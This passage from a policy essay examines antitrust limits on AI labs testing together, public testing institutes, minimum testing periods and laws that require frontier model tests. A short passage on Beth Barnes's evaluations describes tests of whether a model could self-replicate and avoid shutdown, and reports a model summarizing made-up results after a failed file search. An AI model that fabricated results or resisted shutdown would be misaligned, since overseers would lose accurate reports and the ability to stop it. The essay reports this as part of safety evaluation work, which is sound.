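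It is unclear how much joint testing the current legal uncertainty prevents. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most of the harm is invisible because companies quietly abandon projects. It cites the suggestion that antitrust concerns might limit joint tests of unreleased models. That is plausible, but OpenAI and Anthropic also had an obvious commercial reason to leave unreleased models out of their 2025 exercise. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged safety information despite the uncertainty.

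### How EU law compares

The EU also prohibits anticompetitive agreements, but Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows an exception for those that promote technical progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit, and the agreement must neither restrict competition more than necessary nor eliminate it. This gives labs a more explicit way to argue that a joint project has benefits, but a safety argument would still have to meet every condition.

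A 2023 EU regulation exempts many joint research agreements in advance. According to a passage that Felstead quotes from it, companies are most likely to promote progress when they contribute complementary skills. Competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less, and the exemption does not cover agreements to limit output or sales. The leading labs together would probably exceed that share, so they would have to justify their agreement on its own merits.

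Under the European Commission's guidelines, a technical standard normally raises no problem if participation is open, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. A shared virology test could meet these conditions, but a promise not to release any model that fails the test would not, because members would have to comply. US and EU law therefore both make it easier to share a test than to agree on what happens to a model that fails it.

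### What companies and officials said in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to disagree in September 2026 about whether labs needed an antitrust waiver to discuss safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a narrow waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

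The two positions are compatible if they concern different kinds of cooperation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the talks seemed to be about safety work, not a broader agreement to slow development. Amodei also proposed that labs coordinate their pace, which is much closer to restricting output.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He said the companies were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. He was giving his personal opinion, according to the Reuters report *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026).

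The Justice Department sounded more open. Two days later, Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance for AI. He offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

The existing guidance, from 2014, assures companies that they can exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal commentary, describes it as a useful model for sharing information about flaws in AI models, but says it may not settle questions about release timing or the pace of development. Updating the guidance could therefore help the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings without reducing the legal risk of a joint delay.

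By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

A narrower proposal was already before Congress. In July, senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to protect developers that cooperate in good faith only to address specific AI security risks. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) describes this protection as an affirmative defence. Someone could still sue the labs, but the labs would win if they proved they had met the bill's conditions.

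The bill might also cover some joint delays. The legislative tracker PolicyRisk reports in its summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, that developers could coordinate "limited delays or restrictions" after notifying the Justice Department in writing. Courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or increased the security risk. Felstead proposed similar conditions for pauses.

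Gold reported in September that senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Lawmakers were still pushing for other additions to the bill in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In early December, it was unclear whether the exemption would become law.

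Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Chamber doesn't name the experts or say how many it consulted, so their answers are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

The experts' preference for guidance seems right for joint testing. Labs probably don't need an exemption to build tests together, and they could ask for a business review before starting. Guidance may not be enough for a joint delay, because it cannot change the Sherman Act or stop a private plaintiff from suing.

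### Whether safety standards protect the largest labs

Many critics of an exemption fear that the leading labs would use safety standards to keep out smaller competitors. AI Central argues that large labs already have the safety teams, auditors and board committees that such standards are likely to require, while smaller companies and open-weight developers would have to add them. A compliance cost of $10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 20% for one with $50 million.

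Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who called the planned standards body a cartel, also objects to letting a few companies with shared commercial interests write the rules under an antitrust waiver. The labs' influence over the tests could matter more than the cost, because labs that chose the level of risk at which a model fails could affect when a competitor's product reached the market.

Sharing tests would reduce the cost of safety testing, as would exempting models without dangerous capabilities. Felstead also lists support for smaller labs as one benefit of pooling computing power for safety work. But a standard should not exempt a dangerous model because its developer is small, since the developer's size does not make the model any safer.

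Open-weight developers can't monitor everyone who downloads their models, so a standard that required monitoring would exclude them however safe their models were. A fairer standard would measure what a determined user could do with the model after retraining it. Open-weight models can pass such a test, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did.

Some open-weight models would fail a safety standard, and their developers would have fewer ways to fix them. A lab that keeps its model on its own servers can add filters or restrict access, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. This puts open-weight developers at a commercial disadvantage, but it also reflects a difference in danger, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Smaller developers would have much better grounds to complain if a standard rejected their models because they had no monitoring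 team, regardless of what users could do with the models.

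## Government testing and rules that bind every lab

A government can build safety tests with public money, so that no lab has to find partners to share the cost. It can also require every lab to test for a minimum time, whereas labs that agreed on a minimum among themselves would risk an antitrust case. Britain and the United States already provide some public testing, but few laws require a lab to test its models.

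### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and a small division of the US Commerce Department test some frontier models before release. The American division recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its testing agreements with the major developers are voluntary and focus on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

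Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That would put the British budget at about $80 million. At the prices Canal quoted, CAISSI's entire budget would buy 100 to 200 zero-days. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, it would employ 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing power.

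CAISSI has also struggled to keep its leaders. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has filled in since. The British institute has recruited from the labs. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a team at OpenAI that worked on dangerous-capability evaluations, according to Steven Adler, who worked for her (The Cognitive Revolution, *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*).

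The table compares the two institutes. The testing times come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who used an AI model to collect them from public documents and then spot-checked them.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million, from the Associated Press' ratio | $10 million |
| Time with Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 8 days | A one-week window |
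| Time with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3 working days | A one-week window |
| Publication | Research and the free Inspect software | Had stopped publishing its reports on models by August 2026 |

The British institute's larger budget did not get it more time with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research also received early versions of the model but decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. More public money would help the institutes prepare better tests, but labs would still decide how long the institutes had to run them.

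President Trump tried to get the government more time with an executive order on 2 June 2026. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that agencies must develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order gave the agencies 60 days to act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence.

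CAISSI has stopped publishing its findings, which makes its tests less useful to everyone else. Customers can't give a careful lab credit for results they never see. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISSI had stopped. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope the White House's attention will bring more money.

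### What public testing saves a lab

If a government pays to build a test suite, labs pay none of the building cost. If government staff also run the tests, labs save part of the running cost.

A lab gets the full saving only if it can stop building similar tests of its own. At present it can't, partly because it needs results during training, months before an institute sees the finished model. Most of a lab's staff also presumably can't use classified tests, though classification may keep those tests out of training data. An institute could solve much of this by giving labs one set of tasks to run on checkpoints and keeping a second set hidden for the final check.

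Public testing can also make the delay worse. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the government's 30 days. A rival that declines the voluntary tests can release sooner, so a lab may gain more by declining them too as the tests become more thorough.

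Governments also have a free-riding problem. British taxpayers are paying to test models that mostly come from American companies, and people in every country that uses those models benefit, so each government has a reason to leave the expense to others. A levy on the labs would at least move the cost from taxpayers to the companies that create the risk. If six large labs split an $80 million annual budget equally, each would pay about $13 million a year, and none could keep selling its models without contributing.

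### How a common standard relieves the pressure

Beth Barnes, who now runs METR, argued in a 2023 talk that good tests could make it easier for labs to be careful together. She expected that a company would build a catastrophically dangerous AI either because it wrongly believed the system was safe, or because it knew the risk but expected someone else to do something just as dangerous.

A good test corrects the mistaken belief. It also gives labs a specific standard to agree on, such as adding a certain safeguard once a model can do a certain thing. If every lab accepts the same standard, none has to fear that a rival will ignore the danger.

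Barnes's team was then testing whether a model could copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The OpenAI model text-davinci-003 was far from able to do this. In one trial, it searched a file, found nothing, and then summarized results it had made up. Barnes thought labs might agree more readily to safeguards against dangers they did not expect soon, because they would not have to give anything up at first.

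She hoped friendly labs would adopt a detailed standard that governments could then make compulsory. Labs adopted safety frameworks, and lawmakers built on them. But a voluntary promise becomes harder to keep as models approach the danger threshold. Anthropic weakened its own in February 2026, before any government had required the whole industry to keep a similar promise.

Barnes admitted that her tests were expensive and relied on human judgement, so an auditor's opinion of a lab could affect the result. But she thought a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training should spend at least a few percent of that on checking for catastrophic risk. At 3%, a company spending $300 million on a training run would spend $9 million on testing, nearly as much as CAISSI receives in a year.

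### Adler's minimum testing period

In April 2025, Adler proposed a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI. Every company with a new frontier model would have to test it for at least a set time. A careful lab could then take that time without worrying that a rival would use the time to get ahead.

Suppose the minimum is 30 days and two labs finish their models in the same week. Neither can reach customers a month early by skipping its tests. A lab could still do little testing during those 30 days, but in the two-lab example it would save only the 10 that the tests cost and lose the 40 that testing is worth to it.

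Adler saw this pressure inside OpenAI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when another developer allowed a risky use without a particular guardrail, OpenAI gave that real weight in deciding whether to do the same. OpenAI later wrote similar reasoning into its *Preparedness Framework*.

Besides a number of days, he thinks a minimum standard could cover how many people test the model, how much computing power they use, which threats they look for and how they look for them. He calls the idea "far from a panacea" and accepts that there may be better ones.

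The start of the testing period matters as much as its length, because a lab may use a model internally long before releasing it. Adler wants meaningful tests before any sensitive internal use. METR also wants early tests, and adds that labs should avoid developing models that their safeguards can't handle. A government would find internal use much harder to police than a product launch, so it would probably need inspectors, or protection for employees who report violations.

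Adler also describes an alternative that sets no minimum testing time. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of very large models to put a safety plan on record, and could have made them liable if they behaved unreasonably and their model caused a catastrophe. Each lab could have chosen the tests that suited its model, but a lab might still have rushed if it thought a catastrophe was unlikely, or if the damages would far exceed what it could pay.

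### When a compulsory delay makes models worse

In an opinion piece about the June order, Potarazu argues that a 30-day review could be little more than symbolic if the government lacks sound methods and the expertise to use them.

A fixed delay could even do harm. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two labs whose systems become better and safer the longer they work on them. In the main example, a system's quality after development time t is

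q = 1 − e^(−t)

and the harm it causes is (1 − q)². The lab that releases first gets 70% of the market, so each wants to release just before the other. Both end up releasing at t = 0.38, when quality is only 32% of the maximum and harm is 0.47. The best time for society is 2.64, when quality is 93% and harm is about 0.005.

If a regulator makes each lab wait 0.19 between declaring its model finished and releasing it, and bans changes to the model in the meantime, the labs still want to release at 0.38. They therefore take the wait out of their development time and declare their models finished at 0.19. Quality falls to 17% and harm rises to 0.68.

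A minimum quality standard avoids this. If no lab may release a model before it reaches 93% quality, a lab gains nothing by finishing early, and both labs release at the best time for society. In Qi's example, a tax on harm closes only 54% of the welfare gap between the unregulated race and the best outcome, because each lab still wants to be first.

Qi's result depends heavily on the ban on changing models during the delay. If labs can keep improving their models while they wait, the delay makes the released models better instead of worse. A testing period should therefore let a lab fix the faults it finds, and the repaired model should then go through a shorter set of tests.

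The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it assumes that more development always makes a model safer. That is doubtful, because a few more months of training could make a model much better at hacking. But the paper's main lesson for regulators seems sound, that a law should specify what a lab has to show as well as how long it has to wait. A minimum time is still useful because without one, a lab could claim to have done six weeks of careful work in a few days.

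### Which laws require testing

The table separates laws that require tests from laws that mainly require labs to publish information. It gives training compute as a number of calculations, and 10²⁶ is ten times as many as 10²⁵.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and report serious incidents | These duties have applied since August 2025 |
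| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations | Published in July 2025; voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers with more than $500 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Mainly disclosure | Takes effect in January 2027 |
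| Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier developers | Disclosure; accounts differ on whether it also requires audits | State law |
| California's SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | Certification by approved private bodies, in return for some legal protection | Introduced in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, with duties that vary by size | Independent audits, risk plans, published information and incident reports | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 |
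| White House Accord | Six companies | Internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |

The EU AI Act comes closest to a common minimum for testing. It requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models, although their own staff can do the work. Companies can use the code of practice to show that they comply, but signing it is voluntary. The code's 20 business days for testing are similar to Adler's minimum period. miclchen found few recent cases in which an outside tester had that long. METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, the longest access time documented for a recent model.

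The American state laws are weaker on testing. Qi notes that California replaced the vetoed SB 1047 with SB 53, which requires disclosure but no test of quality. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* describes the New York and Illinois laws as disclosure-based too. If Illinois also requires audits, as some accounts say, their effect would depend on what the auditors examine, because an auditor could confirm that a lab followed its own safety plan without testing any models.

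Disclosure can still put pressure on a lab, because outsiders can point out when it breaks the safety framework it had to publish. But a lab with an undemanding framework can comply fully and still release sooner than a careful rival, so disclosure alone does little to reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would add independent checks to US federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed it from a 269-page draft they released in June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading labs.

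Under the bill, the government would license private organisations to assess whether labs had adequately reduced the risk of catastrophe, and could revoke the licences of those whose work proved unreliable. The non-profit Fathom (2026) has long promoted this approach and welcomed the bill, but wants the government to have more power to make companies fix problems early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

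An auditor could lose its licence for approving a dangerous model, but a catastrophe that exposed its poor work might never happen or come years later. As with SAFA, labs that could choose their auditors might pick lenient ones. The government could assign auditors itself or regularly repeat a sample of their tests.

The bill would also move responsibility for the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois to the federal government, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The original draft would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Labs would no longer have to pay to comply with several sets of rules, but if the federal standard were weak, states would find it harder to set a stricter one.

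OpenAI supports the independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said Congress could combine the draft's separate bills into one for a vote in December. None had reached the House floor when he spoke.

Anthropic has proposed thresholds for the stricter, aviation-style system that Amodei favours. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases*, the system would require outside testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, or for developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The government could block or delay a model that posed severe biological, cyber or autonomy risks. Of the American proposals,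 this one would do most to reduce the cost of waiting, because no covered lab could gain by releasing a model that had failed.

### What the White House Accord leaves out

The White House Accord is a one-page document that President Trump signed on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that its controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then checks the controls too, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems.

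The Accord covers Meta, which was not expected to join SAFA's first assessments, and xAI, which is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum. It also includes monitoring during training, which a rule tied to public release would leave out.

The National Law Review points out that the Accord names no agency to supervise it and sets no penalties for companies that break their promises. It does not say who qualifies as an independent auditor, what methods the auditor should use or whether anyone must publish the results. One company could hire six specialists for four months and another could pay a consultant for a short report, and both could say they had complied. The Accord also sets no minimum testing time, so a lab that tests for longer than its rivals runs the same risk of falling behind them as before.

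The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. If Congress adopts a detailed standard from those meetings, the Accord will have followed the route Barnes described. But there is no deadline, so companies could keep discussing standards for years.

### Rules that go out of date

AI tests become outdated quickly, so a law that named specific tests could soon require labs to spend money on useless work. Adler advises against investing in multiple-choice tests, even on frightening subjects, because models are now so capable that these tests reveal little.

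Fathom thinks the law should set the goal and let competing auditors improve their methods. The National Law Review similarly expects that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests will outlast technical instructions for building a model. But a phrase such as "adequate mitigation" can mean very different things to a careful lab and a careless one. Vague rules could bring back the original problem, with each lab choosing the least testing it can defend.

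A better compromise is probably for Congress to write the stable requirements into law and leave the choice of tests to a technical body. The law could set which developers have to test, how much time they must allow, who checks the work and what happens after a failure. The technical body could replace old tests each year, but it would need a fixed timetable and enough money to keep up, because a regulator that still relied on old tests would give the public false reassurance.

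### Labs abroad and labs below the threshold

A national rule does not stop a foreign lab from releasing a model elsewhere. Qi warns that companies may launch first in places without the rule, and Adler expected some to withhold products from Europe in response to strict requirements there. A lab that tests carefully for the European market might still lose customers to a faster rival in Asia.

A government with a large market has some influence over foreign labs. If the United States required models to pass tests before going on sale there, a Chinese or French company would have to pass them to reach American customers. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, though largely to control content. Open-weight models are the hardest to regulate this way, because anyone can download one from a country where its release was legal.

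The rules could also miss small developers. If better training methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, a dangerous model that takes 10²⁵ calculations to train today would take a quarter as many in two years, well below the EU's threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover that model, but also many harmless ones. Anthropic's revenue and spending limits would cover a rich company that trains efficiently, but not a small one.

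A government could narrow this gap by requiring a wide group of developers to run a short automated test and reserving the expensive tests for models that score near the danger level. Based on the costs in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, the short test might cost a small company hundreds or thousands of dollars instead of millions.

A common rule with these gaps is weaker but still useful. A careful company most fears losing customers to its closest rivals, and most of those are large American companies that sell in the same markets. A rule that bound them would remove much of the pressure to rush, even if it missed a start-up with a weaker model. The rule would give less protection as foreign and smaller labs caught up.

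### Why shared tests and common rules need each other

Lawmakers can require good tests only if someone has built them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework for federal rules specified the limits on state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, danger thresholds or assessors. Most of what the system would need did not exist yet.

The EU has run into the same problem. Qi notes repeated delays in writing its technical standards, and warns that a standard nobody can define precisely may cause delay instead of checking quality. Tests of agents are especially immature. Sayash Kapoor, who helped develop the shared benchmarking software, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious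 mistake made along the way.

Labs could build many of these missing tests together. Adler was surprised by how much evaluation work the companies duplicated despite having the Frontier Model Forum, and said he would not expect Toyota, Honda and Ford each to have built everything so differently from scratch. If the labs gave a regulator a finished suite, the regulator could base a rule on tests that the labs' own engineers had already shown to be practical. The regulator would have to set the pass mark itself, because the labs would gain from a low one.

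A pool of shared tests also needs a legal requirement, because the pool can't make a rival lab use them. Once a legal minimum removes the gain from releasing early, the remaining reason to skimp on testing is its cost, which pooling reduces. Pooling also lets smaller companies meet the standard when they can't afford to build their own tests.

The US uses both government testing and binding rules for car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. A manufacturer doesn't have to invent its own crash test or worry that a competitor will sell cars that ignore the standard. AI testers would need to replace their tests far more often than car testers do, and CAISI's $10 million a year probably wouldn't cover the cost.
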